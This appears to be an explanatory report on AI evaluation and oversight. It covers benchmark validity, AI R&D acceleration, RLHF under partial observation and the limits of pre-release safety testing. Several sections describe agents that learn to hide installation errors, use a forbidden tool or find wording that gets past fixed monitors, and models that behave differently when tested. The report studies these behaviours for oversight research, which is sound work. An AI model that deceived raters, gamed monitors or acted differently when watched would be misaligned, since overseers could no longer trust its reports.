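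The correlation with capability also depended on the choice of measure. Ren and colleagues looked at two measures of calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score correlated very strongly with capability because it also improves when a model is right more often. Calibration error, which measures only that match, correlated weakly. More capable models looked less safe on tests of hazardous knowledge because they knew more that could help an attacker.

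A safety test can still be informative when its scores correlate highly with capability. A correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variation unexplained (1 − 0.8²), and an unusual fault in a model would show up there. The correlation can also change as developers train for new things. For instance, acceptable replies about self-harm dropped with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, and nobody could have inferred this from the general upward trend in capability. In other cases, safety and capability measures overlap by design. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains on the company's Intelligence Index partly to fewer hallucinations, so a higher score can reflect better reliability as well as greater skill.

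### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

A benchmark has construct validity if its scores reflect the concept it is meant to measure, such as reasoning or harmlessness. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic review of construct validity in 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine learning and natural language processing conferences. A team of 29 experts recorded how each benchmark's creators defined the concept, chose the tasks and scored the answers.

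Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used statistical methods to compare models, so readers of the rest often couldn't tell a real difference from chance. Around half of the definitions were vague or contested. 27% of the benchmarks relied on convenience sampling, meaning their makers used whatever questions were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a maths exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may be weak evidence of how it handles larger numbers.

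Any index built on such tests has the same problems. Averaging many benchmarks reduces random error, because lucky and unlucky results tend to cancel, but it doesn't reduce errors that the benchmarks share. If they all use tasks with short, checkable answers, adding more of them gives a more precise estimate of performance on such tasks but doesn't measure performance on other kinds. The review recommends that benchmark makers analyse the errors models make, which helps an overseer more than a precise average does, because the errors often suggest what to fix.

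### Where a single number is enough

A single number is a good signal for some decisions. Suppose a company's policy is to run expensive safety tests on any model that is markedly more capable than the last. That policy depends only on general capability, which an index estimates better than any single benchmark. An index also helps with spotting trends, since a change of pace over two years is easier to see in one line on a chart than in 40 lines that start and stop at different dates. When models differ along only one axis, reporting many separate scores would mostly repeat the same information.

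Buyers choosing between models need to know the cost as well as the score, and the two together give them most of what they need for a first shortlist. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same score, 53. Argon used 62,000 output tokens (pieces of text) per task, compared with Astra's 27,000, but with an introductory discount it cost $1.99 per task, compared with $3.26 for Astra. At full price, Argon would cost $3.98 per task.

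It is hard to choose a repair from a benchmark score alone, because the same drop can have several causes that need different remedies. A model's coding score may fall because the model has become worse at programming, because it now refuses some harmless requests, or because someone changed the software that runs the model during the test. Separate scores for each type of task would narrow down the cause, but overseers would probably still need to read some of the failed attempts to find it.

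### Google DeepMind's steady index

The dispute over whether AI is speeding up AI research shows how much can depend on using evidence that fits the question. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, but it also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved.

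Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The Argon model scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more computing power and organisational investment. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, the model card lists both of the lab's critical capability levels for machine-learning research (automation and acceleration) as not reached.

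A month later, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In this process, AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

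The report and the interview may both be right. A steadily rising index means total progress kept its pace, but that progress has several sources. Suppose an index rises by 10 points in each of two years. In the first year, human researchers contribute 6 points and extra computing power contributes 4. In the second year, good ideas are harder to find, so humans contribute 3, computing power 3 and AI 4. The index shows no acceleration, yet without AI the second year's gain would have been only 6 points. Separating the three contributions would require evidence about each source, such as an experiment in which some teams work without AI.

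The 88% figure has a similar limitation. An engineer who steers nine of every ten code changes might spend four hours on each, or one hour with better tools. Her output could nearly quadruple while the share of changes needing a human stayed at 90%. The share also doesn't show whether she checked the AI's work or just told it to carry on.

| Signal | What it helps to settle | What it leaves open |
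|---|---|---|
| Steady index | Whether models are improving faster than before | How fast they would improve without AI's help |
| 88% of code changes need a human | How often people still take part | How much work they do, and how well they check |
| "A major factor" | Whether the lab's chief thinks AI's help matters | How large the effect is |

Timing may also explain some of the difference, since the interview came after three more models. The definition may too, because Kavukcuoglu's recursive self-improvement includes the partial automation that the October report had already acknowledged. He had a commercial reason to make the lab's progress sound impressive and gave no figure, so his statement is weak evidence about the size of any speed-up. However, the steady index is not strong evidence against a large contribution from AI.

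METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, came closer to separating the causes in an 11-week investigation at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It looked at model performance, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR used the compute data to rule out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

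METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence had several plausible readings, and that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check the attribution.

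Output volume would have been a much poorer guide to progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. The periods differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but engineers can ship eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress. More code also means more to review, and neither an index nor a count of code changes shows whether reviewers are keeping up.

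### Fourteen metrics and the oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that cover the extent of automation, the pace of progress and the state of oversight.

| Source of data | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI scores on research tasks; comparisons of AI, human and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage; misalignment tests; reductions in the compute needed for a given performance |
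| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work, by level of oversight; incidents in which AI subverted research |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; how the company divides its compute; compute's share of research spending; actions AI systems may take with and without approval |

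The aim is to track the oversight gap, which Chan and colleagues define as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They distinguish the oversight achieved from the capacity for it, since a company may have skilled reviewers and good tools but not use them, perhaps to save money. Automation can widen or narrow the gap. AI systems produce detailed logs, and they can take over routine work, which leaves researchers more time for checking. But researchers may spend that time building stronger models instead, and those who stop writing code may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors in it.

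The most direct measure of the gap is the share of AI-generated work that turns out to have defects, broken down by how much oversight the work received.

| | Defects after full review | Defects after light review | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter | 10 of 500 (2%) | 30 of 500 (6%) | 4% |
| This quarter, if people review less | 4 of 200 (2%) | 48 of 800 (6%) | 5.2% |
| This quarter, if the AI's work is worse | 13 of 500 (2.6%) | 39 of 500 (7.8%) | 5.2% |

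The overall rate rises to 5.2% in both cases. In the first, the company should restore full review, perhaps by hiring more reviewers. In the second, it should find out what has gone wrong with the model or its instructions. An overseer with the split figures can tell the two cases apart, provided the company hasn't changed which kinds of work get full review. If it has started sending only the riskiest work to full review, the rates in both columns could change even though the model is the same.

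Unfortunately, Chan and colleagues expect this metric to take companies the most effort. Someone has to label each piece of AI-generated work, record who checked it and look for defects afterwards, and defects that nobody finds will not be counted. They think the easiest oversight metrics to start with are how far AI takes part in important decisions, how researchers spend their time, and what AI systems may do without approval. These can warn that a gap is likely, but they don't show whether errors are getting through.

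The gap has no agreed unit of measurement. Companies and regulators may disagree about how much oversight is worth its cost, so Chan and colleagues look at whether the need for it is growing or shrinking rather than how much is enough. They argue that the metrics are most useful in combination. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work rise, that is more worrying than either change alone. Some of the figures are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest reporting them confidentially to auditors or governments, or as industry-wide totals.

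### When metrics decay

Even a wider set of metrics can become less reliable as people work to improve the numbers, an effect known as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart first described it in 1975, in relation to monetary policy. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that the problem is especially severe in AI because benchmarks directly influence what developers train models to do, and models adapt to them without anyone devising a way to cheat.

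Developers never see some tests, but many well-known tests aren't hidden from them. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, developers treat popular benchmarks as training goals, and none is truly held out. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records a gain of 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be very hard. The gain may reflect real ability, practice on similar questions, or both.

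Gasser and colleagues recommend using several metrics that constrain one another. For a hiring system, they suggest measuring how well it identifies suitable candidates, whether selection rates are equal across groups, and whether performance holds up in different contexts. A developer who raises accuracy by rejecting more people from one group would then do worse on the selection-rate metric. If the three were combined into one score, a gain on one could offset a loss on another without the overseer seeing it.

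Tracking many metrics works only if they miss different problems. OpenAI had many favourable results before the April 2025 update, but none covered flattery. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on incomplete objectives also applies to any list of metrics, however long, that leaves out something people value. Adding metrics also produces more false alarms, which someone has to investigate or learn to ignore. If each of 14 independent metrics has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm in a given month, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%.

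When a metric decays, Gasser and colleagues want overseers to study how it decayed before replacing it. They compare this with the Hubble Space Telescope, whose main mirror had the wrong shape because the contractor's testing instruments were miscalibrated. The distortion was consistent, so it helped reveal what had gone wrong. For AI, they list warning signs such as sudden saturation (when models reach the top of a scale), shrinking differences between strong systems, and benchmark gains without matching gains in real use.

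A public test can saturate because models have improved or because they have learned its questions. If scores rise from 60% to 90%, an overseer can investigate the cause by giving the models new questions of the same kind and difficulty. A score near 90% on the new questions suggests that the models have improved and need a harder test. If the score is instead near 60%, this suggests that they have learned the public questions, so the developer's training data needs attention and the overseer should distrust other public scores from the same period.

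Secret questions make this check possible. *Gemini 4 Carbon Tops an AI Ranking With 60% Hidden Tests* (Linford, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis hid 60% of the tests in its index in October 2026. But outside researchers can't examine hidden questions for the flaws that Bean and colleagues found in public ones. Protecting a test against practice makes its construct validity harder to check, unless an independent reviewer sees the questions in confidence.

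Gasser and colleagues also call for regular independent reviews, evaluators with different incentives, and sunset clauses, under which a benchmark expires unless someone shows that it still works. They acknowledge that existing institutions can't yet do this, and they don't estimate the cost. Much of the money would go on collecting data about what happens after release, because showing that a test still predicts real failures requires counting those failures. Each time a benchmark expires, a trend line ends, and a regulator that wants to connect the old scores to the new ones has to run both tests side by side for a while. Regulators would also lose some of the simplicity that makes a single threshold easy to enforce, since a company can dispute a judgement based on five conflicting measures much more easily than a score below a fixed limit.

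## Training on feedback from people who see only part of the work

When developers train a model on people's judgements, gaps in what those people see can change how the model behaves. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers use its scores as a reward signal in training. ChatGPT users' thumbs ratings also served as a reward signal for GPT-4o.

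Raters can be wrong about what they are judging. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they believed it was holding the ball. Raters have more opportunities to make such mistakes with AI agents that browse the web or install software, since much of the agents' work happens in the background. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF does when raters see only part of the work.

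### How training comes to favour appearances

In their model, a trajectory s is the full sequence of states that an agent's actions bring about. Its return G(s) is the total reward, meaning how good the trajectory really is by the rater's own values. The rater sees only an observation o = O(s), such as a log file. She then forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each trajectory that might lie behind the log. Her estimate of the return is the average over those possibilities:

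V(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) · G(s).

When she compares two logs, o and o′, she prefers o with probability σ(β(V(o) − V(o′))). The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch AI's index, and β measures how reliably she picks the log she thinks is better.

Standard RLHF treats each choice as a comparison of two full trajectories, although the rater saw only their logs. The score it learns for a trajectory s is therefore G_obs(s) = V(O(s)), the rater's estimate from the log. Two trajectories with the same log get the same score, even if one is harmless and the other disastrous. Training then adjusts the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) to maximize the average G_obs, written J_obs, whereas the rater would want to maximize the average true return G, written J. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of G_obs more precise but brings it no closer to G.

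Lang and colleagues assume that raters calculate expected values correctly apart from some random error. They call this optimistic because real people make other mistakes too. They also note that if the rater knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, her ratings would be right on average, and J_obs would equal J. The problem arises when the agent changes during training and the rater's beliefs about its unseen actions become outdated.

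### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For any trajectory, the overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Only one of them can be above zero for a given trajectory. Averaged over everything a policy does, they become E⁺ and E⁻, and

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with a reference policy, if raters overestimate it more (a higher E⁺) and it looks better to them (a higher J_obs). The overestimation is part of why it looks better. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything.

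A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower E⁻ but also a lower J. The agent gives the rater a more accurate picture, but the harm to its performance outweighs the benefit. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who has one hour a week with an adviser. If she spends the whole hour proving how much work she did last week, the adviser is better informed, but they have no time left to plan the next steps.

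Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't get the top rating, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. The selected policy has a higher rating (J_obs) than the best policy but a lower true value (J), so the gap between its rating and its true value, E⁺ − E⁻, must be larger than the best policy's. Either its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification.

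### An installation that fails out of sight

In one of their examples, an agent installs a driver and can then install a toolkit that needs it. The driver is worth 1 point. Installing the toolkit earns 10 points if it works and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also hide error messages, and the rater would take off one more point for a hidden failure if she knew about it. When a log shows only the driver, she thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there or to have hidden a failure.

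| What happened | What the log shows | True return | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver and toolkit installed | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| Toolkit failed, error visible | One success, one error | −4 | −4 |
| Toolkit failed, error hidden | One success | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stopped after the driver | One success | 1 | −2 |

Suppose the toolkit installs successfully half the time. An agent that leaves errors visible averages 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and the rater also gives it 3.5. An agent that hides errors averages only 3, but the rater gives it 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, an overestimate (E⁺) of 1.5. RLHF therefore selects the agent that hides errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation.

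A more suspicious rater would help. If she were more than 5/6 sure that a log showing only the driver meant a hidden failure, she would rate it below an openly failed installation, and hiding errors would no longer improve the AI's rating.

But suspicion can also cause harm. Suppose the toolkit has only a 10% chance of installing, so the agent should stop after the driver and collect 1 point. If the rater is 90% sure that the resulting log conceals a failure, she rates stopping at −4.4. She rates an open attempt at the toolkit at −2.5, which is its true average, so RLHF selects the open attempt. The agent makes a nearly hopeless attempt just to show that it isn't hiding one, which is overjustification. In this example, if the chance of success is between zero and one third, no level of suspicion leads to the right policy. Trying the toolkit with errors hidden always gets a better average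 rating than stopping, because a failed attempt leaves the same log as stopping and a successful one is visible and rated higher.

In another of their examples, the agent installs a programming language and then an add-on library. A successful library installation produces no message unless the agent turns on detailed logs, which the rater dislikes. The agent learns to skip installing the library if she readily assumes that silence means success, and to produce the logs if she doesn't. Lang and colleagues ran both examples with a simulated rater, and the agent switched behaviours where the theory predicted, except in four settings of the library example.

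### What no amount of feedback can settle

Lang and colleagues then ask whether developers could do better by accounting for the rater's limited view. This is a question of identifiability, meaning whether unlimited evidence of the available kind could single out the true answer.

If raters see everything, unlimited comparisons can identify the best policy. The curve σ is invertible, so how often people prefer one trajectory to another determines the difference in their returns. These differences fix every return up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. If raters see only logs, their choices determine only differences in V(o), which is an average of the returns of the trajectories that might lie behind a log.

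In the driver example, a successful toolkit installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had chosen to hide errors. Suppose the rater thinks these two cases are equally likely.

| Outcome | What the log shows | True return | Rival return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolkit installed, errors set to be visible | Two successes | 11 | 1 |
| Toolkit installed, errors set to be hidden | Two successes | 11 | 21 |
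| Toolkit failed, error visible | One success, one error | −4 | −4 |

A log with two successes is worth 11 to the rater in both columns, since (1 + 21)/2 = 11. Someone with the rival values would make exactly the same choices as someone with the true ones, so no number of comparisons could distinguish them. Even a learning system that knew the rater's beliefs perfectly might therefore learn the rival values, which strongly reward an agent for hiding errors.

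Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the ambiguity. It is the set of changes to the returns that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce and that average to zero under the rater's belief for every log. In matrix notation it is ker B ∩ im Γ, where ker B is the set of changes that the belief matrix B turns into zero, and im Γ is the set of returns that the matrix Γ can produce by adding up the rewards of states.

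The restriction to im Γ matters because trajectories share states, so feedback on a clear case can settle an unclear one. In the library example, a silent log may mean that the agent installed the library or that it skipped it, and the rater can't see which. But other runs with unambiguous logs pass through the same states as skipping does, so feedback on them determines the value of skipping. If the rater is 90% sure that silence means success and values a silent log at 4.5 points more than skipping, then installing the library must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5 points more than skipping.

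### How far it helps to model the rater

Lang and colleagues tested this in four settings of the two examples. Standard RLHF did not find the best policy in any of them, while a version given the simulated rater's beliefs found it in three. Ambiguity remained in the setting where that version failed and in one where it succeeded, a success Lang and colleagues attributed to luck.

When there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred returns. This is reassuring, since nobody will ever know those beliefs exactly. But modelling the rater can lead to a worse policy than standard RLHF if ambiguity remains. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which this happens with some values that fit the feedback perfectly.

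People also don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of states behind a log, and different raters make different assumptions. Lang and Forré therefore model raters' beliefs about a few features that people care about. In one example, a person rates computer code for security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. She sees all of the code but overlooks the only security flaw in the samples. Because she never believes she is looking at a security flaw, her ratings can't be used to infer how much she dislikes them, and a reward function that gives higher reward for security flaws fits her feedback perfectly.

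If a reviewer misses a flaw in a piece of code, the learning system can correct for it when she also rates a sample with a flaw she does notice. Suppose she gives 5 points to a plain, valid piece of code and 1 point to a similar piece in which she spots a flaw. The flaw lowers her score by 4 points, so the system can subtract 4 points for the flaw she missed. However, the system has to detect both that flaw and her failure to notice it, so it must be better than she is at finding flaws.

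Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to supply this knowledge. They prove that the model of the rater can be inexact, as long as it can represent all the values and ratings that the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They leave testing the proposal to future work.

### The person as a channel of limited capacity

In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025) considers how much information a person's feedback can carry about what that person wants, U. U shapes an internal judgement, H, which shapes the feedback, Y, all within a public context, S, such as the task. The cognitive capacity is the most information H can carry about U, and the articulation capacity is the most Y can carry about H. By the data-processing inequality, Y can't carry more information about U than the smaller of these two capacities. Cao averages that smaller capacity over contexts to get the total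 capacity, C.

For the lower bound on error, suppose there are M equally likely things the person might want. Each has a suitable response with an error of at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a response that suits a different want has an error of at least ε + Δ. Every learner's average error is then at least

(ε + Δ) · (1 − (C + log 2) / log M),

or zero if this is negative. Suppose there are 1,024 possible wants, so that log M is 10 bits, and that a suitable response has no error while any other is completely wrong. If the feedback carries 4 bits, the average error is at least 1 − 5/10 = 50%. For comparison, a person who made her wish perfectly clear 40% of the time and conveyed nothing otherwise would also transmit 4 bits on average, and the learner would be wrong about 60% of the time. An error of 10% would require at least 8 bits, or 17 bits with about a million possible wants.

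The number of training examples doesn't appear in this bound, so Cao concludes that adding labels can't push the error below it. That conclusion depends on Cao's assumption that the learner gets one piece of feedback about each want, which means additional examples concern other wants. If a person answers twenty questions about the same preference, the answers together count as the feedback, and their combined capacity may be much larger than that of a single answer. RLHF often collects many comparisons that reflect the same broad values, so the bound probably limits it less than it first appears to.

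The upper bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a model can do on new cases than on its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error is at most

training error + √((KL + log(1/δ)) / 2m),

where m is the number of examples and KL measures how far training has moved the model from a starting point that didn't depend on the data. Cao shows that the expected KL is at most mC plus some further terms, so the same capacity appears in both bounds.

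This makes the upper bound very weak. If KL is replaced by mC, the square root is at least √(C/2), with C in nats, however large m is. For the 4-bit channel, that is about 1.18, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1. A bound calculated from capacity can be informative only if the capacity is below about 2.9 bits. A developer might get a tighter guarantee by calculating KL directly, which doesn't require knowing the capacity.

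The bounds also assume that examples are independent and that the possible wants are clearly separable. For both bounds to apply to the same error, the training data must come from the same mix of wants that the lower bound uses. The developer must also be able to calculate the expected true error from the feedback, or at least bound it by known constants. This requires knowing how people's wants turn into feedback, which is much of what developers are trying to learn.

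Capacity is hard to estimate because nobody can observe U or H directly. It also depends on how common each want is in each context, so a figure for one group of users may be wrong for another. Checking whether raters give the same answer twice wouldn't be enough, because a rater can miss the same flaw every time. Cao lists measuring capacity in real settings as future work.

Even an accurate figure would not show which information gets through. Suppose what a person wants consists of ten yes-or-no facts, and their feedback conveys nine of them perfectly. The learner has to guess the tenth and is wrong half the time, but the lower bound is zero when C is 9 bits. If the missing fact is whether the person minds hidden errors, a developer needs Lang and colleagues' analysis to find the problem. Cao suggests that sycophancy may appear when training has used up the useful information in feedback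 and starts to fit its quirks. This is plausible, but Cao offers no experiments, and a single blind spot can produce similar behaviour in Lang and colleagues' model.

In *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, Nixon (2026) combines the two concerns by asking which situations a less capable receiver can tell apart. In one example, an agent with more memory distinguishes 781 classes of past events and an agent with less memory distinguishes 289. If all classes are equally common, the more capable agent must send at least log₂(781/289), or about 1.4, bits per step to keep the other from confusing situations that call for different actions. The required rate can be lower when some situations are far more common than others, by up to a factor of 19 in Nixon's tests. Those tests used small simulated environments, and Nixon treats applications beyond the theorems as qualitative.

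### Whether AI assistance restores what raters miss

An AI system that reads the whole record could report what a rater missed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, tested a version of this idea on three small language models. In one task, the models answered questions by searching for information but also had a forbidden tool that gave access to the correct answers. They used the tool in fewer than 1% of cases before training, but all three used it in more than 99% after ordinary training that rewarded only the outcome.

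That result fits Lang and colleagues' theory well. Results were less clear in a role-play task where models could admit or conceal mistakes and hidden motives. Ordinary training raised the deception rate from 88% to 93% in one model but lowered it from 69% to 31% in another, so judging agents by incomplete evidence doesn't always make them more deceptive.

Li and colleagues then added a monitor, which reads the full record and quotes evidence of any deception, and a verifier, which checks the monitor's claims. The agent loses reward when the verifier confirms a claim. Li and colleagues compared this setup with one using monitors that stayed the same throughout training.

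| Forbidden tool use in the search task | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Fixed monitor that gives verdicts | 100.0% | 99.7% | 37.0% |
| Fixed monitor that writes critiques | 48.0% | 97.3% | 24.8% |
| Monitor updated during training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the updated monitor, the models also answered more questions correctly without the tool than they had before training. In the role-play task, deception fell to between 6% and 9%, though with wide margins of error. For the 8-billion-parameter agent, a 3-billion-parameter monitor worked about as well as one the same size as the agent.

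The fixed monitors caught simple deception at first, but the agents eventually found wording that got past them, and training reinforced that wording. A fixed monitor is much like a rater whose beliefs about the agent don't change as the agent does. Updating the monitor makes it more like the rater in Lang and colleagues' theory who knows the agent's policy.

The method also depends on the verifier's accuracy. A correct report earns the monitor at least c points more than a wrong one, so honest reporting remains the monitor's best option as long as the verifier's average error on any report is below c/2. Among other things, the verifier checks whether the monitor's quotations appear in the record. When Li and colleagues removed this check, the verifier approved about half of the false claims, and the agent went back to using the forbidden tool almost every time.

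No human raters took part in training, so these experiments don't test whether people would make good use of an AI assistant's reports. The monitor could also read every step, including the forbidden tool use. Even a complete record wouldn't show consequences that come later. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes hidden actions from cases where users mispredict how an interaction will affect them afterwards.

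Lang and colleagues mention the simpler option of combining ratings of partial evidence with a smaller number of ratings of the full record, which take more effort. In the driver example, suppose people inspect a random share f of runs in full and training averages the ratings. A hidden failure then scores −5 when they inspect it and −2 when they don't, or −2 − 3f on average. An open failure scores −4, so hiding errors would lower the average score only if people inspected more than two thirds of runs. If they took off a further 10 points for each hidden failure they found, inspecting about 16% of runs would be enough.

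## Safety tests before release

Before a new model is released, its developer and sometimes outside testers run behavioural tests, which put the model in situations where it could misbehave. They record what it writes and does, often including its reasoning text, and use the results to predict how it will behave in real use, where the situations may be different.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, and the testers check whether it sabotages safety research. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* contrasts tests like this with capability tests, which measure what a model can do. One success can show that a model has a capability, whereas it is harder to establish whether a model will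 misbehave when it has the chance. A hundred clean results make frequent misbehaviour unlikely, but they are weak evidence against a fault that appears once in 10,000 cases, or only in situations that nobody tried.

### How often random tests miss a rare condition

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how far off a tester's estimate can be when a fault depends on a condition that is rare in tests but common in use. In one of his examples, a self-driving car encounters snow on very few test drives but may encounter it on almost every trip for a customer in a snowy region.

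Suppose a faulty model and a safe model behave identically except under a dangerous condition, which arises in a share ε of test inputs and a share δ of real use. Under that condition, the faulty model's loss is higher by L, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester runs m tests, drawn independently at random, sees only the outputs, and estimates the model's average loss in real use.

Each test misses the condition with probability 1 − ε, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. When that happens, the results look the same whichever model the tester has. The two models' average losses in real use differ by δL, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between them is off by at least δL/2. If the tester is equally likely to have either model and all the tests miss, the estimate will be on the wrong side half the time. Multiplying these together gives an expected error of at least

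½ · (1 − ε)ᵐ · δL/2 = (δL/4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ.

The error in the worse of the two cases is at least the average over both, so this is also a lower bound on the worst-case expected error.

Suppose the condition arises in 1 of 100,000 test inputs and 10% of real use, and the loss gap is 1.

| Number of tests | Chance that every test misses the condition | Worst-case expected error is at least |
|---|---|---|
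| 10,000 | 90% | 2.3 percentage points |
| 100,000 | 37% | 0.9 points |
| 300,000 | 5% | 0.1 points |

If the safe model never fails, the faulty one fails in 10% of real use, and after 10,000 tests the tester will probably have seen no sign of the fault. The bound is also lower than it could be, because it counts only estimates on the wrong side of the midpoint. For any single estimate, the errors for the two models add up to at least δL, so their average is at least δL/2. Counting all the errors doubles the bound, to about 4.5 percentage points for 10,000 tests.

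How closely tests match real use can matter far more than how many tests are run. If a condition that can trigger a fault arises in about one test in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of meeting it. If the fault shows up only half the time when the condition holds, the tester needs about 600,000 tests for the same chance of seeing the fault. But if the condition arises one time in ten in real use, a tester who could draw inputs from real use would need only 29 tests for a 95% chance of meeting it.

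### Testers who choose where to look

Srivastava's bound compares two models that agree perfectly except under the dangerous condition. Real faults often leave traces elsewhere. A car that handles snow badly may also be slightly worse in heavy rain, which would give its testers a hint. Srivastava says that the bound applies to worst cases and does not imply that typical trained models have such hidden conditions. It also assumes that the tester sees only outputs and has no data from real use. (He derives a separate bound for testers who can probe a model's internals.)

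The assumption of random testing is the least realistic, because an engineer who suspects a problem with snow can test the car in snow. Srivastava therefore also considers testers who choose each test based on earlier results. He assumes that dangerous inputs are scattered at random among all possible inputs, so every new test has the same chance ε of hitting one, however the tester chooses it. The worst-case expected error is then at least (εL/4)(1 − mε). With the numbers above and 10,000 tests, this lower bound is about 0.0002 percentage points, which is negligible.

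The bound is so small because scattering makes the condition, on average, as rare in use as it is in testing. Srivastava points out that this construction can't produce a large gap. To get a large gap that even a skilled tester can't find, he has to assume that someone in the deployment environment holds a secret key for producing the dangerous inputs, and he has to make standard but unproven assumptions from cryptography. Such a case resembles deliberate sabotage much more than an ordinary fault. For ordinary faults, the random-testing bound is mainly a reason to think hard about how customers will use a model and to test those situations on purpose.

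### Two models that pass the same tests

More tests of the same kind may not help. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) asks whether even unlimited test results could uniquely determine how a model behaves in every situation. This treats testing as a question of identifiability, as Lang and colleagues did for human feedback.

He describes a model by its policy π(a | h, z), the probability that it takes action a after a history h of inputs and actions. Here z is any information available to the model that correlates with being tested. The testers observe only a finite set of histories. Suppose two models act identically on every history in that set but differently on some others. The probability of any test record is the product of the probabilities of the testers' inputs and the model's actions, averaged over z. These probabilities are the same for both models,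 so both produce every possible record with the same probability, and no analysis of the records can tell the models apart better than chance.

The theorem assumes that such a pair of models exists, and its conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. The proof doesn't need z, since two models that don't detect the test could also agree on the tested histories and differ elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional and accepts that tests can find violations and measure how well a model behaves in the situations tested. For an overseer, the theorem matters most when the two models need different remedies and the situations in which they differ are common in use.

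His simulation of an agent that must cross a field of lava has both features. In tests, the safe bridge always has visible guardrails, but in use it has them only half the time. One agent avoids the lava everywhere, while another takes a risky shortcut where it sees few guardrails. He ran each agent 100,000 times in each setting.

| | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
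| Agent that takes shortcuts | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Another million runs with guardrails would not have separated the agents. A few dozen without them almost certainly would have.

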